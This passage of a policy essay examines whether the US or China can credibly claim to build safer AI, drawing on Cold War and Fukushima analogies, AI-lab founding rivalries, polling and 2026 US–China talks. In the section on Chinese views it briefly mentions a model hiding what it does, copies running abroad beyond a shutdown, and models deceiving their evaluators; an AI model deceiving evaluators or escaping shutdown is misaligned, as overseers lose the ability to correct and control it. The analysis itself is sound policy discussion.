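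The safety claim about AI is a judgment of the same kind. If officials in Washington and Beijing would each believe their own developers were safer whatever the facts, their belief is no evidence either way. One side may still be right, as many confident drivers were. Finding out which one requires evidence that would have been different if the belief were false. Unlike a speech by an American vice-president, the Shanghai laboratory's test results in favour of Claude and Gemini are evidence of that kind.

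### The German atomic bomb

The physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb believed they were racing Hitler and might be losing. Many thought Germany could be two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014). They had good reason to worry, since scientists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in 1938 and Werner Heisenberg, one of the greatest living physicists, had stayed in Germany. HistoryNet adds that the Germans had begun uranium research two years before the Americans and had quickly repaired a Norwegian heavy-water plant after an Allied raid. American planners assumed that Germany's best scientists had the full support of its industry, and any other assumption would have been "unsound and dangerous", in a phrase the museum quotes.

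There was hardly a race with Germany to build the atomic bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had concluded before 1943 that an attempt to make a bomb would probably fail, and they never built anything on the industrial scale of the Manhattan Project. Heisenberg said after the war that in the spring of 1942 he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" to ask their government for 120,000 workers.

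He said this at Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German scientists and secretly recorded them. The recordings, which Walker discusses in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, show that the Germans also believed they were ahead. In June 1945 Heisenberg begged to meet British and American scientists to tell them about his group's latest theories. When he heard about Hiroshima in August, he first guessed that the story came from "some dilettante in America".

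The scientists soon found a more flattering explanation for their failure. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the others that they had not built a bomb because the physicists had not wanted to, "on principle". Otto Hahn replied that he did not believe it. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, concluded that the German effort was a real weapons programme and that its members knew what they were doing.

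American officials took a long time to check whether they were in a race with Germany to build an atomic bomb. They did not set up the Alsos mission, a team that followed the Allied armies in search of German scientists and papers, until late 1943. This was partly because their own project was so secret that ordinary military intelligence officers were not allowed to know about atomic energy, and so could not have recognised signs of a German programme. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, the team found German documents in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, who later called the documents "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind even in reactor research.

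The project continued after the Germans gave up on building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, asked to leave when he learned this and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Holdren, in *Retrospective*, Rotblat was the only scientist to quit on moral grounds after the German failure became clear. Others at Los Alamos had joined for the same reason as Rotblat. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled that those with a conscience most often said they stayed because they were curious to see whether the theory worked. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

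By then the purpose of the Manhattan Project had changed. Rotblat wrote that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies.

Those who first feared a German atomic bomb were right about Nazi aims but wrong about Germany's progress, and only one man changed his plans when that error was corrected. A German monopoly on the bomb would have been a disaster, so someone who in 1941 saw even a one in ten chance of it could reasonably have supported a crash programme. But Walker thinks that without the apparent German threat there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 and no nuclear arms race immediately afterwards.

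### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many American officials concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more missiles than the United States and might be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked on the problem. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) quotes his later recollection that Americans felt they were again "in a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent".

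The table compares successive American figures with what the United States later established.

| Who estimated, and when | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|
| National estimate, August 1958 | Perhaps 500 in 1961, or by 1962 at the latest |
| US Air Force, 1960 | About 200 by mid-1961 |
| US Army and Navy, 1960 | About 50 by mid-1961 |
| US Air Force, September 1961 | About 50 in mid-1961 |
| Other agencies, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
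| National estimate, October 1963, looking back | Four first-generation launchers in the field, plus some at the test range |

The 1960 figures come from Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history. The September 1961 figures come from the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, and the last figure comes from its *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*. The United States had about 40 operational ICBMs in the autumn of 1961, so there was a gap in America's favour. Bird and Bird think this had probably been true since 1959.

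The mistake came partly from effective Soviet secrecy and from the boasts of Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, about mass production that wasn't happening. Before satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, nobody could prove that missiles were absent from such a huge country. But self-interest made the error larger. The air force, whose budget depended most on the threat, produced the highest estimates and still rejected the lower one after the photographs arrived. Politicians used leaked figures to try to discredit President Eisenhower. A 1968 CIA talking paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, says that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, though the CIA had an interest in reaching that conclusion.

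Frontier developers that warn about China are in a position somewhat like the air force's. They know more than most people about the technology, and they gain from chip controls, government contracts and light regulation. Their warnings could still be right, as the air force was right that the Soviet Union wanted many more missiles. By October 1963 the Soviet Union had between 105 and 120 operational launchers.

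The government partly corrected itself when the truth came out. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told the public that America was well ahead. The new estimate also gave the Pentagon a sounder basis for deciding which weapons to buy, and President Kennedy later ordered a study of how the error had arisen. Yet the missile programmes begun or accelerated after Sputnik mostly continued, and by 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Such mistakes can fuel an arms race by pushing a rival to build more.

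### The secret American germ programme

The Soviet Union made a similar mistake about the United States. President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the government destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, according to CISSM's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union was then beginning to expand its own programme, which became by far the largest in history, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

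Staff in the Soviet biological weapons programme heard that the Americans had a secret one of their own. Soviet officials assumed that America had ignored the ban on such weapons, the Los Angeles Times (2007) reported. They probably found this easier to believe because they were ignoring the ban themselves. Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of Biopreparat, the programme's civilian arm, in 1988, told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities there (*Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, 1999).

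American intelligence had helped to mislead the Soviets. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme, found that American agents had spread false stories about secret germ weapons after 1969. They believed this "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax production, as quoted in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

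It is less clear that the belief explains the whole programme, which dated from the 1920s. Moscow had also been accusing the United States of using germ weapons since 1949, and all those accusations were fabricated, according to Leitenberg's testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Some leaders may have repeated the story about a secret American programme because it kept their scientists working. Whether or not their leaders believed it, the scientists could regard an illegal weapon as a defence against a less scrupulous enemy.

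The programme's known victims were Soviet citizens. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Alibek visited Fort Detrick, the former centre of American germ warfare research, in December 1991, and later said the visit had convinced him that there was no American programme. He left Biopreparat within months and emigrated to the United States. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed and ordered an end to it, but the Federation of American Scientists says it continued at least into the 1990s.

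### "It could not happen here"

The first three cases were mistakes about a rival's weapons. The Fukushima accident tests the safety claim more directly, because Japanese officials had compared their own precautions with a foreign country's.

After the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, the Japanese nuclear industry and its regulators assured the public that such an accident could not happen in Japan. They had sound engineering reasons. Chernobyl-type reactors had no full containment building, and the nuclear reaction could speed up when the cooling water turned to steam. In Japan's reactors, losing water slows the reaction, and a strong containment structure surrounds the core. A committee of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission studied the disaster and reported in 1987 that Japanese rules needed no urgent changes.

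Soviet officials had been just as confident after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, which they blamed on capitalists' preference for profit over safety.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded its backup generators. The operator, TEPCO, had designed the plant's defences for a wave of 5.7 metres. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

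A commission set up by the Japanese parliament called the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident "profoundly manmade" and said it "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". TEPCO's own staff had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but managers put off acting on the figure. Regulators had told designers that they need not plan for a long loss of all power, because engineers would soon restore it. The commission found that the regulators had come to serve the industry they were supposed to supervise. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency blamed a widespread Japanese assumption that the country's plants were "so safe that an accident of this magnitude was simply unthinkable".

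The comparison with Chernobyl had been accurate. No Japanese reactor exploded in the way the Soviet one had, and Fukushima released much less radioactive material, partly because of the containment. But the officials had shown only that their reactors were safe from one kind of accident, and they stopped looking for others. Someone who infers that American companies are less likely to lose control of AI because their models resist jailbreaking better would likewise be treating safety from one kind of risk as evidence of safety from another.

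Japan's response was the most thorough of the four. It gradually shut down all its reactors, replaced the regulator in 2012 and let plants restart only under stricter rules. It could make these changes because the country could survive the accident, though terrible, and learn from it.

### How much four mistakes can prove

These cases are famous because somebody was wrong, so they can't show how often such judgments fail. Experts have also erred in the other direction. The historian Houghton describes how American experts agreed that the Soviet Union could not have an atomic bomb before 1953, but it tested one in 1949. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warns against racing on mistaken intelligence, but also says that not every such race has been a mistake.

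Three of the cases test the premise that the rival won't stop, rather than whether one's own side is more careful. On that premise, AI differs from the German bomb because nobody has to guess whether Chinese companies are building advanced models, which anyone can download. Outsiders can't see whether Beijing is hurrying towards superintelligence, or whether it would continue if America agreed to slow down. That uncertainty is closer to what Americans faced over Soviet missiles, when they had seen a successful test and inferred a crash programme from it.

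More worryingly, Groves' project and the American missile build-up both carried on after their original justifications were found to be false, having acquired new purposes, budgets and careers. A country that races on AI because of a belief about its rival should therefore not count on stopping if the belief turns out to be false.

### Someone other than Google

Companies have argued for more than a decade that it would be better for them to develop AI than for their competitors to do so. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", structured so that the technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. The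 two men and several others founded OpenAI that December. The emails became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Altman's message contains the first premise and the conclusion, but little about why Google would be worse. Musk was more specific in a 2016 email. He wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. Yet DeepMind's founders had worried about dangerous AI before OpenAI existed, and had asked Google for an ethics board when it bought the company in 2014.

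The founders soon had the same suspicion of one another. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that he was proposing a structure that could let him become the dictator. Musk left the board in 2018, and at the end of that year he told his former colleagues that they had no chance of being relevant next to Google without billions of dollars a year. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

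A group of senior OpenAI staff, including Amodei, then left over how the company was handling safety and whether they could trust its leaders. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk started xAI in 2023, presenting it as an alternative to OpenAI and Google, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each company gave a reason to expect that its own people would build better AI.

Safety practices did improve in some ways. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a method for training AI from human judgments, and OpenAI later used a version of it to make ChatGPT more helpful and less harmful. Their work shows that rivals could improve safety by working together, without either one having to win. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the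 next May. These policies are the best evidence that a careful newcomer can raise standards, although the companies have since weakened some of the promises.

The number of competitors also grew. In 2015 Google had a long lead in talent and computing power. By 2022 it had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it had not released to the public, partly because of the risk to its reputation. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November ended this restraint. Google's managers declared a "code red", and within four months the company had opened its own chatbot to the public. OpenAI's founders had feared that Google would be reckless if it was first, but in this case OpenAI released its chatbot first and Google hurried to follow. Google had probably held LaMDA back to protect its search business as much as the public, though the delay would have been useful whatever the motive.

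Today's safety grades only partly support the founders' judgments. In the AI Safety Index of July 2026, OpenAI scored slightly better than the company it was founded to beat, and Anthropic scored slightly better than OpenAI, which its founders had left. xAI, whose founder had made the same kind of argument, scored far below all three. The founders who expected to be more careful were therefore right in two of three cases, but by less than half a letter grade, and by then all of them were racing to develop AI.

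The model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that extra competition might outweigh a modest advantage in carefulness. With the same skill range (0.5) and enmity (0.5) as in the earlier five-team example, and nobody knowing anyone's skill, going from two teams to four raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%. Real companies are not identical, and some of these competitors would probably have appeared anyway. Nobody can say how careful Google would have become without OpenAI. But a founder who promises to build AI more safely than the leader has to consider how the leader is likely to react, and that the next founder will promise to be safer than him.

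### What outsiders think

People in other countries have less reason to favour either the United States or China. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries, not including China, whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. The first three rows come from Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, and the last from its *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*.

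| Regulator | Median who trust it | Median who don't |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |
| Respondents' own country | 55% | 32% |

The last row looks like the own-side bias that Oskamp found, but that bias isn't universal. Trust in one's own country ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece, and in most countries supporters of the governing party trusted it more than other people did. Americans were divided about their own country, with 44% trusting it and 47% not, but only 13% trusted China. The United States therefore led China by 31 points among Americans, while the medians for all 25 countries differed by 10 points.

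People in other countries also tend to favor the United States over China, but by a smaller margin than Americans do, and more of them distrust the United States than trust it. Their views vary widely by country. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States, while people in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia were more likely to trust China than not. Only 7% of Japanese people trusted China.

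These people don't have a side, but they aren't necessarily well informed about AI. In Turkey, 57% of those who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who did not. In Spain, 54% of adults under 35 trusted China to do so, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. Both age groups were judging the same government, so their answers probably depend more on their general opinion of China than on knowledge of its filing rules. Pew also asked about governments rather than companies, and did so before SB 53 and the White House accord existed.

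The survey is better evidence of whether people in other countries would accept the American argument than of whether the argument is true. An accident with advanced AI would endanger Mexicans and Germans as much as Americans. In most of the countries surveyed, people broadly distrust the United States to regulate the technology and have more confidence in the European Union, which has none of the leading AI companies.

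## How does the belief push both countries to go faster?

The US and Chinese governments each ask the world to trust them with advanced AI, and each fears what the other would do with it. This can lead to a security dilemma, in which what one state does to feel safer makes another feel threatened and respond in kind. Both can end up in more danger even if neither wants a fight. The political scientist John Herz named this pattern in 1950.

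Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI could meet both conditions. If the first superintelligence could disarm every other country, attack would have an enormous advantage. And a data centre looks the same from a satellite whether its owners want time for safety research or want to dominate everyone else, so Americans who want a lead so they can be careful can't easily prove that to China's military.

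The theory applies only if both governments mainly want security. If one wanted to dominate the other whatever happened, its rival's fear would be justified and reassurance would not help.

### How the loop works

The loop starts with each side trusting its own intentions. In spring 2026 Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, wrote on X that the "real threat to AI safety" was any country but the United States setting the global standard. The post appears in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Transformer's history of the China argument in American politics. In July a Chinese envoy told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that China was a pioneer in helping other countries share the benefits of AI.

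Because each country trusts its own developers to build safer AI, it sees the other's progress as a threat. In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic, which said America was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and compared the contest to the space race.

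Fear of the rival then becomes a reason to loosen rules at home. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. The release can't have caused Trump's decision, but David Sacks soon used it to justify that decision, saying R1 showed that Trump had been right to scrap an order that "hamstrung American AI companies".

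Governments also try to hold the rival back, which confirms its fears. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when it came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the opening line made things hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Americans worried about accidents have particular reason to want those people to succeed.

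China then responds with measures of its own. Before the September 2026 summit, Asia Times (2026) described a Chinese consensus that more American curbs would only push the country's firms towards self-sufficiency. RANE reported that Beijing was exploring limits on exports of its own advanced models. Americans can cite either development as a reason to hurry, and the cycle repeats. If the two countries keep matching each other's speed, they face more danger without either gaining a lead.

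These examples are good evidence of what officials said and did, but weaker evidence that researchers in either country worked faster as a result. American developers would hurry to beat one another even if China had no AI industry. The belief about China has probably done more to block rules and slowdowns than to speed up research directly. For example, Trump and Johnson rejected calls for restraint in September.

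### How the belief became American policy

Fear of China shaped American AI policy before ChatGPT was released. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared. It called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer, citing reporting by WIRED, traces the October 2022 export controls partly to a small group of officials. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked on the commission and earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford.

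After ChatGPT's release, the belief spread among Biden's officials that AGI might be close, might arrive suddenly, and might give whoever had it first a lasting advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls similar beliefs the "dominance doctrine" and points out that it also assumes the people who build superintelligence will be able to control it. People who expect humanity to lose control mostly agree with the doctrine about how quickly AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree with that assumption.

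The Trump administration still treated AI as a race but changed what counted as winning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is closer to ordinary commercial rivalry than to the belief that domestic developers will build safer AI.

The older fear of losing AI to China had returned by autumn 2026. In Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, a collection of interviews, Matt Sheehan says Bessent has claimed that such a loss would be the end, because a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan adds that nuclear security specialists find this very hard to accept. If they are right, being second would be less disastrous than Bessent thinks, and the security dilemma would be milder.

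### Who uses the argument, and for what

Companies helped spread the idea of a race, and many stood to gain from it. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

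The table shows how many different requests the same rivalry has supported.

| Company | What it wanted | How it used China |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More data centres, government customers and looser copyright rules | Mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the AI Action Plan |
| Andreessen Horowitz | The defeat of SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests | Paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" |
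| Meta | No patchwork of state AI laws | Funded a group whose head said such laws would let China "surge ahead" |
| Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI | Told a congressional panel that China was spending three times more than America |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | Warned that China could overtake America militarily if it built powerful AI first |
| Nvidia | Freedom to sell chips abroad | Argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" |

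Anthropic and Nvidia both want America to win, but Anthropic supports chip export controls and Nvidia opposes them. Each position suits the company's interests, since the controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and prevent Nvidia from selling to some customers. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere, but the disagreement shows that wanting to beat China settles very little about policy. Samm Sacks described the temptation to invoke China as an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

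The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported research centres that helped shape Biden's approach to China.

The argument doesn't always work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but his main objection was that it singled out models by size rather than use. California passed SB 53 a year later, and the US Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws although its supporters said it was necessary to beat China. In August 2025, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched a fund to influence elections. It raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

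### Does winning require fewer rules?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) calls the underlying bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice". A government gives up safety rules because it thinks the benefit to national security from each month of extra speed outweighs the danger those rules would prevent. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, the rules would slow developers down a good deal, and racing without them makes the country safer overall.

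Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Stanford's 2026 measurement suggests that the gap has since stopped shrinking. Even so, a lead of several months is a small benefit to gain by abolishing a law that might have protected people for decades, unless AI improves so fast that a few months are decisive.

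The argument about the second assumption relies heavily on other industries. Abiri writes that environmental standards led to Tesla and BYD rather than destroying the car industry. Scott Alexander gives more direct evidence in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, where he estimates that safety bills would add about 1% to training costs. A law that delayed each model by a year would slow developers much more, so the answer depends on the rule.

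Abiri's argument about the third seems the strongest. If weaker rules make it easier for criminals to get help with a biological weapon, the weapon could harm Americans whichever country is ahead. Removing a rule might give American companies a few weeks' lead while also helping dangerous people in other countries build such weapons.

The word "mutually" fits less well, because American politicians have been trying to remove AI rules while China has been adding them. Even so, competition may be one reason China still has no general AI law.

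### How it looks from Beijing

Amodei's proposal to slow down while keeping the American lead got a hostile reception in China. Two days after Amodei published it, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" that would serve nobody's interest. Chen (2026) reported the remark in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the Communist Party-owned Global Times.

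The same newspaper then argued that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who refused had the same goal. In Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, several Chinese experts said that goal was to contain China. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, thought the American companies were nervous because Chinese models were improving fast. He predicted that none would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said Americans assume that other countries "will do to them what they would do to others".

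There is evidence for the suspicion about containment. Amodei asked for caution, tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation in the same essay, so a Chinese reader could reasonably see the safety plan as part of a plan to stay ahead. But Ma's prediction was wrong, since Anthropic delayed its next model in November without waiting for anyone else. The Global Times also chose which experts to quote, and it was unlikely to quote a Chinese scientist who agreed with Amodei.

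Chinese officials have been presenting China as the responsible country. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States had "both the capability and the responsibility" to develop AI well and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). President Xi had said much the same at the White House in September. Roytburg noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that Xi's words closely followed what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before. In July, China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

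This message, like the American one, has commercial and strategic uses. Loosening the chip controls was among Xi's main requests in Washington, and Pakistan, a founding member of the new organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". A country that is behind gains from shared rules that slow the leader and from open technology that it can copy. China's leading companies have also published much less about their safety work than America's have, so the claim to be responsible needs the same checking as Anthropic's claim to be careful.

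Some Chinese confidence about AI safety rests on the power of the state. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo writes that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by simply shutting it down, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible. This is a Chinese version of the safety claim about governments, and it has some force because few democracies could act so quickly. But a blackout in China would not reach copies of a model running on computers abroad, and it would come too late if the model had hidden what it was doing. Some Chinese officials evidently don't think a shutdown would be enough, since Beijing's standards committee warns about models that deceive their evaluators.

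### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

Thompson writes that people in the AI industry often tell him they are not experts on China and then say America can't slow down because China won't. The experts he consulted disagree about what China is trying to build.

Most of the evidence that China is not racing to superintelligence concerns its government. Transformer notes that AI+, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and help the country cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has also made no concerted move to gather the country's computing power in one place, which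 a large state project would require.

Sheehan says China's leaders now care about AI more than any other technology, but they see it as a way to improve many industries. In America, he says, people connect every new result to whether AGI is near. Many American researchers have been drawn for years to the conclusion that it is, but China's leaders have not been drawn to it in the same way.

Chinese companies look more ambitious. In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors at a private meeting that he was devoted to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson cites. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's main objective. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier. He said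 they see themselves as fast followers who can build on American laboratories' work on alignment and security.

Money is weaker evidence than it first appears. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu, now Z.ai, had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI, but Zhipu is one start-up, and Alibaba is far richer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues more carefully that Chinese developers are competing in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, partly because they lack chips and partly because the Chinese government wants them to.

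The two countries may also mean different things by AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found that Chinese scientists tend to expect it to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to picture software that rapidly improves itself. Each vision suits its country's strengths, which are robotics in China and chips in America. Qian concludes that neither side is well placed to recognise what the other is building.

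Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he accepts that AI might one day become powerful enough for the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely. But he objects to acting as if China had already committed itself to such a race.

The public evidence currently supports his view of the Chinese government, though not of every Chinese company. Secrecy could explain why a crash programme doesn't appear in a five-year plan, but it is less likely to explain the lack of any visible move to pool chips. China could be dangerous even without a crash programme, because a company eight months behind the frontier could still build a model it can't control, only eight months later. That is a good reason for Americans to care about Chinese safety work, but it isn't evidence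 that China would overtake America if America took more precautions.

### What the chip controls did

Chinese officials complain about export controls more often than any other American policy, but the controls' effect on Chinese effort is hard to isolate. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before Biden's controls, so it already wanted to be self-sufficient. The controls probably gave Chinese AI companies, which had been content to buy from Nvidia, a stronger reason to want self-sufficiency too.

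Scarcity may also have changed what those companies try to do. Kwan Yee Ng, who heads international AI governance at Concordia AI, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, the controls steered some Chinese work away from the very large training runs that Americans most associate with superintelligence. Usually, pressure would make a rival pursue the same goal faster, but here it would have had the opposite effect.

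After four years of chip controls, the American lead over China is still only several months. Critics can say that the policy has failed, and supporters can reply that there would be no lead without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without controls, but supporters are probably right that selling China many more chips would shrink the lead, because computing power matters so much in training.

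The United States has not kept to one policy on chip exports. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would approve exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, said, "This decision is nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended the change, arguing that AI progress had levelled off, so strict controls would only cut American companies out of the world's largest chip market. The breakthroughs of 2026 have made that premise untenable. David Sacks argued instead that China would have less incentive to develop its own chips if its AI ran on American ones. But Chinese planners cannot rely on a supply that one president cuts off and the next restores. The United States tightened the rules again in November 2026.

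Chip controls slow the rival without speeding up domestic developers, so their main danger is political. Chinese officials who see safety talk and chip controls as one policy will be slower to trust the safety talk.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Despite all this, the United States and China began negotiating about AI risk. AI came up when Trump visited Beijing in May, and the meeting made discussion of the subject more pragmatic, according to Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The talks left out chip controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

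Trump publicly rejected international control of AI. That week, Roytburg reports, he told the UN General Assembly that America would refuse any "globalist scheme" for AI. On the morning of his summit with Xi, he wrote of super intelligence, his name for AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is". Two days later, both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks.

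The United States and China used different names for the subject. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported a White House statement that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". But the official texts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match almost word for word except that the American one establishes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese one an "AI Dialogue". Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reported that the two militaries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

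The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November for their third summit of the year. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

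| Subject | Agreed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round due in November | Any binding commitment |
| Incident channel | A line for warning each other about AI incidents | What counts as an incident, who staffs the line and what follows a warning |
| Guardrails | A minimum for AI safety | A definition of superintelligence, which Trump said they had not gone into |
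| Military AI | Human involvement in decisions | How it would work in practice |
| Speed and chips | Nothing | Limits on development, and American controls on chip exports |

The table has large gaps. The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the details of the incident channel were still unclear, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding on military AI would work. At the summit, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation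 as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

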